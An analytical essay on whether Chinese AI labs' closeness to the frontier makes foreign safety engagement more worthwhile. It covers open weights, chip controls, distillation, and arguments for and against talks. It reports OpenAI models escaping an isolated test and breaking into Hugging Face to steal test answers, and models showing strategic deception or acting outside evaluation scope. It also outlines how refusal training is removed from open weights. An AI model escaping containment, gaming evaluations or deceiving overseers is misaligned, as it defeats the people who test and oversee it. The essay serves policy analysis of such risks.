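# Whether Chinese AI labs' closeness to the frontier makes it more worthwhile to engage them on safety

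## The Chinese labs, open weights and what engagement means

A handful of Chinese companies build AI models that trail the best American ones by months, and most of these companies let anyone download their models. The frontier means the most capable models at a given time, and the public frontier leaves out models that developers keep for their own use. The capability gap is the number of months Chinese models take to reach a measured ability after the leading American models have reached it.

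That gap has narrowed, and people disagree about whether this makes engagement more worthwhile. Engagement here means deliberate contact by foreign governments, firms or researchers with Chinese developers or their overseers to improve safety. Some conclude that engagement has become more valuable because Chinese models can now do more harm. Others think it has become a danger to the American lead because a close rival can make better use of whatever it learns.

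### The developers

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, became famous abroad in early 2025 with a cheap reasoning model, R1. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded DeepSeek with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and has kept control of the company. When DeepSeek first took outside money, in June 2026, Liang supplied about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). Griessel's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (2026) reports that state money made up 27% of the second round of about $15 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* also reports that state-backed institutions were among the investors. DeepSeek released its latest model, V4.1-Flash, in September 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities*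 (2026) describes an October update.

The Qwen team is part of Alibaba, the listed e-commerce group. Its flagship since November 16, 2026 is Qwen4-Max, a closed model. Keeping it closed is mostly a return to Alibaba's older practice, though Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents it as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships. Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026, was the first model in the top "Max" tier that outsiders could download, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Alibaba also said it would soon make smaller versions of the new series available, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

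Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up led by its founder Yang Zhilin, makes the Kimi models. It was still privately held in July 2026, when DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported plans for a Hong Kong listing. Its flagship is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company's product site, Kimi, describes as a further-trained version of July's Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

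Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List of foreign organizations, so American suppliers need a license to sell it controlled technology. Its models are called GLM. By September 2026, DeepSeek was comparing itself with GLM-5.3, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026).

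MiniMax and Tencent come up less often. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong. Its newest model was M2.5 in March 2026, when *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) surveyed the Chinese labs for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Tencent, the listed internet group behind WeChat, is an investor in DeepSeek and also develops its own models. It launched Hy4 in early November 2026.

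A lab's ownership affects who can agree to what. At DeepSeek, the founder can probably decide alone to publish a safety test. An American company that wants to work with Z.ai first needs legal advice on the US Entity List.

### Open weights

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Luong points out that most models called "open" are open only in this sense, because the developer keeps the training data. The license also affects what users may do with the model. Franzen (2026) noted in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input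 rate* that DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash under the MIT License, which allows commercial use.

Who can run an open-weight model depends on its size. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, so only companies, governments and people who rent servers can run it. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released alongside Qwen3.8-Max, has 27 billion parameters. At the same compression it needs about 14 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can hold.

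Chinese labs have several reasons to give their models away. Luong stresses that a free model attracts outside developers, whose work improves the ecosystem around it and draws in more developers. By March 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that openness also lets the labs use programmers around the world as testers. *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) describes companies that accept thin margins to gain market share, in the hope of becoming the standard. It reports that in one week of July Chinese models handled 57% of the tokens (units of text) that American firms processed through the marketplace OpenRouter. Z.ai also courts governments that want a model no foreign power can switch off.

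The Chinese state encourages all of this, but it is less clear how much its support explains. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), credits the government with a substantial but not exclusive role and says its support is not guaranteed to last. Luong leaves open whether the strategy reflects preference or a shortage of chips. Alibaba's decision to close Qwen4-Max suggests that openness is a business choice that a company will reverse when its interests change.

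For safety, the important difference between open and closed models is which safeguards remain after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen prompts and answers with separate filters, watch for suspicious accounts and ban them. It can't do this for copies that other people download and run themselves. Those copies have only the safeguards that were trained into the weights, chiefly a learned tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

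Anyone who holds the weights can undo the model's tendency to refuse some requests. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on examples in which the model complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. The refusals fade but most of the ability remains, because the knowledge was in the model before the developer taught it to refuse. Another method, which needs no training, is to find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edit the weights so that the pattern no longer forms. Either method takes very little computing compared with the original training. The developer cannot recall or patch copies that have already been downloaded.

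Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up better, since a user then has to supply the missing knowledge. Moonshot says it did this with K3.1 Pro, cutting hacking data before it released the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The method has limits, because finding a software flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. The safety of an open-weight model depends almost entirely on what the developer does before release, so engagement has to take effect by then.

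### Distillation and chip controls

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to reproduce them. This can transfer abilities without access to the stronger model's weights. Labs everywhere do it to some extent, and DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models of its own. The dispute is over distillation without permission. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese labs of sending their models huge numbers of queries to copy their advanced reasoning, and in April 2026 the White House described the practice as "industrial scale". Beijing calls the accusations baseless. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that talent, infrastructure and resources explain much of Kimi K3's success.

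American export controls limit a different input, computing power. In October 2022 the US government began restricting sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, to preserve the American lead. Chinese labs still train with far less computing power than American ones. In Luong's figures for 2025, the American company xAI used about 33 times as many operations to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. But the controls have not stopped the Chinese labs. Griessel recounts that High-Flyer stockpiled Nvidia chips before the rules took effect. Gordon reports that the delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on Chinese processors. He quotes Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA–Albright Stonebridge Group, who puts the model's size at 1.6 trillion parameters.

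Washington also tries to limit Chinese firms' renting of chips abroad. In November 2026, TechNode carried a report that Oracle had canceled a $7 billion chip lease with Tencent under American pressure.

### Five kinds of engagement

Engagement covers activities that share little beyond their purpose, so an argument for one can be a poor argument for another.

| Kind | Who does it | What it asks of a Chinese firm |
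|---|---|---|
| Official talks | Diplomats and technology officials of the two governments | Nothing directly; the firm meets the result later, as a Chinese rule or a regulator's instruction |
| Track II dialogue | Scientists, think tanks and former officials, outside government negotiation | Its researchers' time, and some candor about risks |
| Invitations to join company pledges | Governments that host AI summits, and industry bodies | A public signature, then evidence that it kept its word |
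| Exchange of testing methods | Government testing institutes, independent evaluators, other labs | To run tests that others designed, and to share results or early access |
| Material inducements | Governments that license chip exports; firms that sell computing or model access | A change in conduct that the giver can check |

The US–China talks on AI are the main case of official engagement. Unofficial "Track II" meetings, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, bring Chinese and Western scientists together to discuss subjects like loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. Participants can speak fairly freely because none of them can bind a company or a state.

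The best-known pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, from the AI summit of May 2024. Each signatory agrees to publish a safety framework that sets out which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate pledge, the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, under China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). The state think tank CAICT leads that alliance and also tests models. Because a Chinese body invited the companies to sign, the December pledge is not itself foreign engagement, though foreign examples may have influenced it.

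A similar distinction between study and engagement applies to testing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can download an open-weight Chinese model and evaluate it without contacting its developer, which is study. Testing becomes engagement when the two sides compare methods, or when a developer lets outsiders test a model it has not yet released.

Inducements differ from other kinds of engagement because the foreign side gives the firm something it could use for any purpose. Access to American models could be an inducement. Gordon reports that US officials briefly cut some foreign users off from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in mid-2026, and a government that can withdraw access can also offer it. The strategic downside of engagement is whatever it gives a rival or takes from one's own side, such as know-how, access, legitimacy or time. This is much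 smaller for a workshop, which takes a few days and might lead to an incautious remark, than for a shipment of advanced chips, which export controls are meant to withhold.

### The question

The question here is whether it becomes more worthwhile for foreigners to engage Chinese labs on safety as the labs get closer to the frontier. Whether foreigners should engage them at all is an older and broader question.

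A particular piece of engagement is worthwhile when its expected safety benefit exceeds its strategic harm. The labs' closeness to the frontier makes it more worthwhile only if the benefit minus the harm grows as the capability gap, measured in months, shrinks. Someone can consistently think that engagement is worthwhile today but was even more so when China was years behind, or that it was pointless then and is worthwhile only now.

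Both camps could also be right, with closeness raising both the benefit and the downside of engagement but leaving its net value unchanged. If the benefit rose from 2 to 5, in whatever unit, and the downside from 1 to 4, the net value would still be 1.

The expected benefit of engagement is the harm that better safety practice would avert, multiplied by the probability that engagement brings about that practice. A more capable model raises the possible harm but does not by itself raise the probability, and if the probability is close to zero, the benefit is still very small. Much of the disagreement is about the probability, for which evidence is harder to get.

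The answer therefore depends on four questions:

- How close are the Chinese labs? This fixes *g*, and the figure varies with the method of measurement.
- What did the companies promise in 2024, and what did they then do? Their record indicates how far a public commitment shapes conduct.
- Did foreign engagement cause any of the changes in Chinese practice? Chinese regulators, customers or the labs' own worries could have produced the same changes.
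- What does engagement give away, and how far can the foreign side limit it? This sets *C(g)*, and the answer for a shared test may be very different from the answer for a chip.

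## The case that closeness makes engagement more valuable

Supporters of engagement mostly appeal to self-interest. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can have a national security interest in AI safety talks without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing down. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, agree that neither country is ready to slow down, but think the two still have plenty to discuss. This position rests on five independent arguments. Some get stronger as Chinese labs get closer to the frontier, while others depend mainly on how capable Chinese models are in absolute terms.

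### Harm crosses borders

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security-studies center at Tsinghua University, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that "AI risks do not stop at national borders." Knight and Singer (2026) make the same case to American readers of Foreign Affairs in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, arguing that someone in any country can use a model from any country to engineer a pathogen or attack a hospital network.

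They think Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones. They cite US government tests in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Common jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about the models DeepSeek releases now.

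Open weights make the problem worse because nobody can control who uses the models. In The Wire China's interview *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk* (2026), Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said it is certain that "criminals and terrorists will get hold of powerful AI" if Chinese labs keep publishing very good models. He particularly fears an open-weight equivalent of Mythos, the Anthropic model known for its hacking skills. Beijing has reason to share that fear, since criminals could use such a model to attack Chinese networks. In *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, Casper sees the two countries' interests converging on oversight of frontier open-weight models and calls for deeper engagement on it.

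All of this is a good reason to care about Chinese safeguards, but little of it depends on the size of the gap. A model that can find unknown flaws in hospital software is dangerous whether it appears six months or two years after the first American model with that skill. The gap matters because it determines how long defenders have had to fix the flaws.

The weakest step is from "Chinese safeguards matter to everyone" to "foreigners can improve them". Knight and Singer offer a precedent from gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. Scientists around the world objected, and international bodies encouraged China to develop bioethical standards. Beijing punished He, outlawed unauthorized editing of heritable genes and set up a national ethics committee. So China sometimes tightens its rules after foreign criticism, "at least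 on paper", as Knight and Singer put it. But China gave up very little by reining in one rogue scientist, whereas open-weight models are central to its AI strategy.

There is also some evidence that foreign warnings reach Chinese readers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* draws on more than 60 pieces from mainland media about four Western essays on advanced AI. The Chinese summaries were urgent and credible, though they often avoided sensitive subjects such as Communist Party control. A lab's engineers may well read such summaries, but a survey of media coverage can't show whether they then test models differently.

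### Western rules protect only while the gap lasts

If an American rule keeps a dangerous ability out of public hands, and a Chinese lab reaches the same ability some months later and publishes the weights, the rule protects the public only for the months in between. *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) cites a joint US–UK evaluation that put Kimi K3 roughly level with the American frontier of six months earlier. With a gap that size, the rule would protect the public for about half a year, a quarter as long as with a two-year gap.

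The closer Chinese labs are to the frontier, the less time American restraint gains by itself and the more Chinese restraint would add. Mallaby told The Wire China that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, would accept the logic that safety rules won't make the world safer unless Chinese labs sign up to them. Hassabis is also wary of Chinese copying and espionage, and in Mallaby's account, staying ahead is the second-best outcome if no agreement is possible.

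According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Washington's nominally voluntary framework for new frontier models exempts Chinese open-weight models. An American company may therefore already face delays in its home market that Moonshot does not.

People who accept the premise can still draw a different conclusion. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, quotes Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users. He therefore questions the American restrictions. He also dislikes leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies.

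Six months of protection may also be quite valuable. If software makers get early access to a model that finds security flaws, they can fix the flaws before an equivalent model becomes public. A delay is less useful against biological weapons, because nobody can remove people's vulnerability to them in six months.

A more serious difficulty is that Beijing may restrict these models without foreign encouragement. Uren expects it to, because he thinks people will use very capable open-weight models for all sorts of hacking, some of which will embarrass the Communist Party, and the party will not like the political risk. Mallaby met the head of one Chinese AI company who was unsure how much longer it could keep its models open. Mallaby's interviewer asked why talks are necessary if China is going to restrict its models for its own reasons.

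Mallaby answers that domestic control could leave foreigners exposed. China might restrict a Mythos-type model at home while letting companies export the weights, and might even welcome the disruption abroad. Uren sees an opening for Washington to "encourage and shape this regulation to its advantage" before the rules arrive. Both replies make engagement more plausible but limit what it could achieve. If Chinese rules are coming anyway, talks could only bring them forward or widen them to cover exports. With a six-month gap, though, bringing a rule forward by three months would matter.

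Release rules also miss incidents that happen before release. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that the most worrying AI news of July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test, began inside a private research environment before any audit window. Matching release rules in both countries would not have prevented it.

### A small lead cannot pay for much caution

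In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes the remark and optimistically suggests that if China's behavior is the obstacle, Chinese cooperation could change the American calculation.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Anthropic is one of the companies that would have to slow down. If American labs are six months ahead, they cannot delay by a year without losing their lead unless Chinese labs slow down too. Amodei's plan therefore ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

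In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) illustrate the general argument with a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run if the opponent has ten miles to go, but two runners who are both at the starting line should agree to call the race off.

To see why, suppose winning is worth 1, losing −3 and a truce 0. A country with a 90% chance of winning can expect 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 from racing, so it should race. At 50% it can expect 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so it should take the truce. With these made-up values, the truce is better whenever the chance of winning is below 75%. The result depends on losing being much worse than winning is good, and on a truce that both sides would keep.

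Goldstein and Salib discuss the objection that the race may have momentum. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead grows into a large one, and each step ahead is worth more than the last. They reply that near a tie the first steps are worth little and the other side can match them. That reply is less convincing in late 2026 than it was in March 2025. Chinese labs still train with far less computing power, so they may be unable to match a determined American push. Amodei also reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps build its successors. Under those conditions, even a small lead may be worth defending.

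Many safety measures would also cause little delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If that means a 2% slowdown, a lab would lose about a week over a year, which is a small part of a six-month lead. The argument from a small lead therefore applies to deliberate slowing, but hardly at all to ordinary testing or disclosure.

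Even without a truce, knowing more about how Chinese labs work might make American labs less anxious to hurry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that the two countries share ways of testing models for dangerous new abilities, such as evading human control. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports a broader case for talks from Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing. Chu said talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", and also mentioned understanding Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese participants who hear that the talks are meant to gather intelligence will probably say less.

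Information about a rival helps slow a race only if it is reassuring and believable. If American officials learned that a Chinese lab barely tests its models, they would have one more reason to hurry. Goldstein and Salib now think a deal would also require pressure. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they argue that China will refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to secure a deal that binds both sides. Closeness may help a little here, since Beijing would give up less by freezing a six-month gap than a two-year one.

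### Denial has not stopped Chinese progress

Mallaby supported the chip controls in January 2023 because he thought they might keep China from frontier AI. By 2026 he had concluded they had failed. "They're six months behind. That's it," he told The Wire China. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, also think Washington cannot contain frontier AI through export controls. Chatham House adds that sanctions on Chinese firms would not limit the abilities of models already in circulation. It recommends that Britain build up its capacity to evaluate models, which does not require Chinese cooperation.

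The chip controls may have slowed China even though they didn't stop it. Nobody can observe how far behind the Chinese labs would be if they had been free to buy the best chips, but the gap might have been even smaller. Uren thinks the controls are "biting". He relies on two journalists who toured Chinese AI labs in May 2026 and heard the same complaint about computing power from nearly every researcher they met. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls at the White House and is now Mallaby's colleague, told him that the shortage will hurt more as training runs grow. Anthropic also describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial and warns against squandering it.

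Diplomacy can also begin before denial has failed. Uren wants tighter chip controls and talks with Chinese regulators at the same time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Even Mallaby would not drop the controls unilaterally, though he would consider loosening them in return for a safety agreement. Supporters of engagement disagree about that trade. A May 2026 Carnegie Endowment article says Washington should reject any exchange of chips for safety.

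It is harder to say whether diplomacy works any better than denial. At the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy officials who wanted the export controls lifted. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), recent engagement between the two governments has produced little except frustration. Amodei applauds the steps the White House has since taken, around Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

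Nuclear history offers a reason to keep talking despite poor results. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) looks at American decisions on sharing technology that prevents the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Earlier contact helped cooperation with the Soviet Union succeed, while a lack of it hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. Talks that achieve nothing this year may therefore make an agreement possible later. But this reasoning can excuse any unproductive meeting, so it needs some test of progress, such as whether China starts sending technical experts.

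Mallaby's impression of Chinese attitudes also calls for caution. He found people raising AI safety unprompted in about 30 conversations over eight days, mostly with researchers and technology companies. His translator warned him that this was a conversation among elites and that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but acceleration.

### Chinese labs have something to offer

Engagement would be easier to justify if knowledge flowed both ways. Xiao gives an example from July 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), several of its models, including an unreleased one, escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability, then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to steal the test's answers. Xiao writes that the agent "was ultimately contained with assistance from an open-source Chinese model" made by Z.ai, and sees this as evidence that international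 cooperation is important.

It is safer to say that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 helped investigate the intrusion at Hugging Face than that it helped contain it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion. Staff then tried to analyze the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. So Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to work through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline and find out which credentials the intruder had touched. The disclosure lists the steps that removed the intruder separately and doesn't mention GLM-5.2 in them. OpenAI's account is looser, saying that Hugging Face had begun "containment and forensic reconstruction" with open-source models.

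The episode is also poor evidence for cooperation with Chinese labs. Neither company mentions any contact with Z.ai, whose published weights Hugging Face could use without asking. Hugging Face also received no safety knowledge. It needed a capable model that would read malicious code without sending stolen credentials outside the company, and an equally good American open-weight model would have worked. GLM-5.2 was useful because no outside provider could refuse Hugging Face's requests, but this also makes open weights dangerous when malicious users have them.

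Others drew different lessons. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, took the case as proof that guardrails make American models less competitive. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face and whose business depends on open models, used it to argue for them. In its disclosure, Hugging Face said the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI responded by giving Hugging Face's defenders special access to its own models, which deals with the original problem without any Chinese involvement.

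Chinese research provides better support. Concordia AI, a research group cited in a Jewish World Review column, found that China's monthly output of frontier safety papers rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Knight and Singer point to the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which evaluated 18 language models in seven areas of serious risk in July 2025. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs of strategic deception in several. But a count of papers measures only volume, and Knight and Singer still judge that China lacks America's technical infrastructure for measuring catastrophic risks.

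Closeness strengthens this argument in one respect, because a lab that is months behind the frontier, unlike one that is years behind, may meet problems that others haven't already studied. The German Marshall Fund lists Kimi K3 among the models that acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations in 2026, alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Foreign labs would benefit from knowing exactly what happened. They can read Chinese papers and test published Chinese weights without engaging anyone, so contact is most useful for learning what a company can keep to itself, such as incident details and tests of unreleased models.

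For now, the safety information America could share with China is probably more valuable than what China could share in return. The Center for American Progress quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who thinks a good way to influence China is to "honestly show what we're observing and what we're doing about it". The center proposes starting talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident. It also suggests that American labs might gain from publishing their research on controlling AI even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could build the methods into the open-weight models that others download.

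## The case that closeness makes engagement a worse bargain

Critics worry about what a rival gains from talks, though few want Washington and Beijing to stop talking. They think a rival that is months behind can do more with those gains than one that is years behind. McGuire, a former White House official, adds in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that closeness makes Beijing a worse partner. Writing shortly before the presidents' summit of May 2026, he put the gap at eight months. He thinks Beijing fears falling further behind more than it fears terrorists with a dangerous model. As long as Beijing believes it can catch up, he expects it to use safety talks to seek technology and to refuse any limit that would hold it back.

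### A small lead is easy to lose

Suppose, for illustration, that contact with American experts saves a Chinese lab two months of work. A lab that was 24 months behind would still be 22 months behind, but a lab that was six months behind would close a third of the gap, and two more such gains would bring it level. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that an AI dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

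But a lab close to the frontier also has less to learn. A team that can train Kimi K3 already knows most of what a workshop on testing could teach it about building models. McGuire himself calls computing power the most critical input, and expects China to produce only about 2% as much of it as American firms in 2026. A briefing on how to test for bioweapons knowledge wouldn't add to that supply. A large shipment of processors could plausibly gain a lab two months, but most meetings would probably gain it far less.

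The lead can also shrink because American labs slow down. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, advises the US government to talk but sign nothing, and cites two treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage. Japan abandoned it in 1934 and built freely, after the other navies had spent years planning around its limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. R Street thinks an AI agreement would be prone to both kinds of failure, because AI has no equivalent of tonnage and outsiders can't tell a lab that complies from one that cheats.

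Closeness makes cheating on a pause more rewarding. If American labs honored a pause, a rival two years behind would have to cheat for about two years to catch up, and someone would probably notice. A rival six months behind would have to cheat for only six months, which leaves less time for anyone to notice.

R Street may be too pessimistic about verification, since computing power is a rough equivalent of tonnage. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that a country can hide $1 billion of chip purchases but would struggle to hide $100 billion. He was writing about smuggling, but the same difficulty would help an inspector. An inspector in China would still miss the chips that Chinese firms rent in Malaysia. R Street objects only to binding limits, and it recommends crisis channels and continuous dialogue, neither of which requires anyone to slow down.

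### The lead as time to test

A lead may make AI safer, because a developer that is well ahead can test a model for longer before releasing it. Amodei has long argued for the chip controls that would protect such a lead. In January 2025 he wrote that well-enforced controls would determine whether China obtained the millions of chips that very powerful AI would require. If it didn't, he argued, the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves for a time, and might make that lead last by using AI to build better AI. A year later the Trump administration was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Amodei compared this to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in an interview on January 20, 2026, reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

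Anthropic's *2028*, published on May 14, 2026, connects the chip controls to safety by describing two versions of the year 2028. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes in its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China cannot match a 2028 breakthrough until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules. In the other, Chinese labs are a few months behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without adequate testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

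Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs, so it gains commercially from the controls it recommends. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also points out that in 2017 Amodei warned that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Someone who fears a close race can try to prevent it either by agreement or by getting far ahead, so his warning doesn't strictly contradict Anthropic's recommendation. But the article argues that trying to get ahead has blocked agreement, and that nobody can establish globally acceptable guardrails without China.

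A lead improves safety only if the leader uses it for safety work. American labs were ahead in July 2026, yet OpenAI's models still escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face that month. American labs also compete with one another, so a six-month lead over Moonshot gives Anthropic no extra time against OpenAI. The American labs would need a common rule or an agreement among themselves to use a national lead for longer testing.

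In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions whether a large American lead makes AI safer. He cites a model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, in which adding teams raises the risk at low levels of capability but lowers it at higher ones. That result is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead, so it supports his doubt only indirectly.

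Ding's other objection is that a lead of a few months matters much less if AI spreads as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies. His research on more than ten of them found that they took decades to spread, and electricity changed armies mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* likewise ties the value of chip controls to how soon superintelligence arrives. Ding also mocks forecasts in which transformative AI is always two years away, but that part of his essay has become less convincing since May. His point about slow adoption holds up better, because an army can be slow to adopt even a very capable model. It applies less to hacking, where an attacker can use a new model within days.

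McGuire argues that a longer lead would help the United States bargain. He wants Washington to tighten export controls until the gap reaches 18 or 24 months, and to keep talking to Beijing meanwhile. He thinks Beijing would then fear American models enough to want limits on them, and would comply with a deal because it expected Washington to detect and punish cheating. Ding replies that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if negotiators later want to use the chips themselves to verify a deal.

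On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centers. Three days later Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The pressure did not prevent an agreement, but this one requires little of either side. It is only a small test of McGuire's claim that China would refuse meaningful constraints on its ability to catch up, since none were on offer.

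### The record of past cooperation

Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), published on the website of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that Beijing turns cooperation on public goods to its own advantage. Its authors, Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, are senior fellows at the foundation, a hawkish Washington think tank. Their four main examples differ considerably in their relevance to AI safety.

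In 2006 China signed an agreement that put Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor at the center of its nuclear program. Over the next decade, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical and design data from the company, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. This is a serious warning about joint industrial projects. But the purpose of that agreement was to build an American design in China, whereas two governments can compare tests for dangerous AI behavior without either handing over a model.

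China voted for United Nations sanctions on North Korea and says it follows them. In 2022 the G7, the European Union and three other countries asked China to stop helping sanctioned petroleum products reach North Korea, without success. This is a closer parallel to a safety pledge, because China accepted a rule and then, by these governments' account, failed to enforce it. But enforcing the sanctions risks instability on China's own border, while keeping pathogen recipes from terrorists protects China too. A pledge to withhold profitable open-weight models would be more like the sanctions, because keeping it would mean giving up profit.

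The third example is COVID-19, which Force Distance Times says probably came from a Chinese laboratory that had received American money. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, notes that the FBI, the Energy Department and, as of January 2025, the CIA consider a laboratory accident in Wuhan the most likely origin. The origin is still disputed, and even a laboratory accident would not show that American funding caused it. The article also complains that Beijing withheld critical information in the first weeks of the outbreak, which does not depend on where the virus came from. This complaint bears directly on the planned hotline for AI incidents, which is useful only if each side reports early. Still, if Beijing fails to use the hotline, that does Washington very little harm unless officials take silence to mean that nothing has happened.

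Coal is the weakest example, because building coal plants at a record pace in 2023 did not by itself break China's main climate pledge, which was to peak emissions before 2030. The article also includes no case in which cooperation worked, so it cannot show how often cooperation fails.

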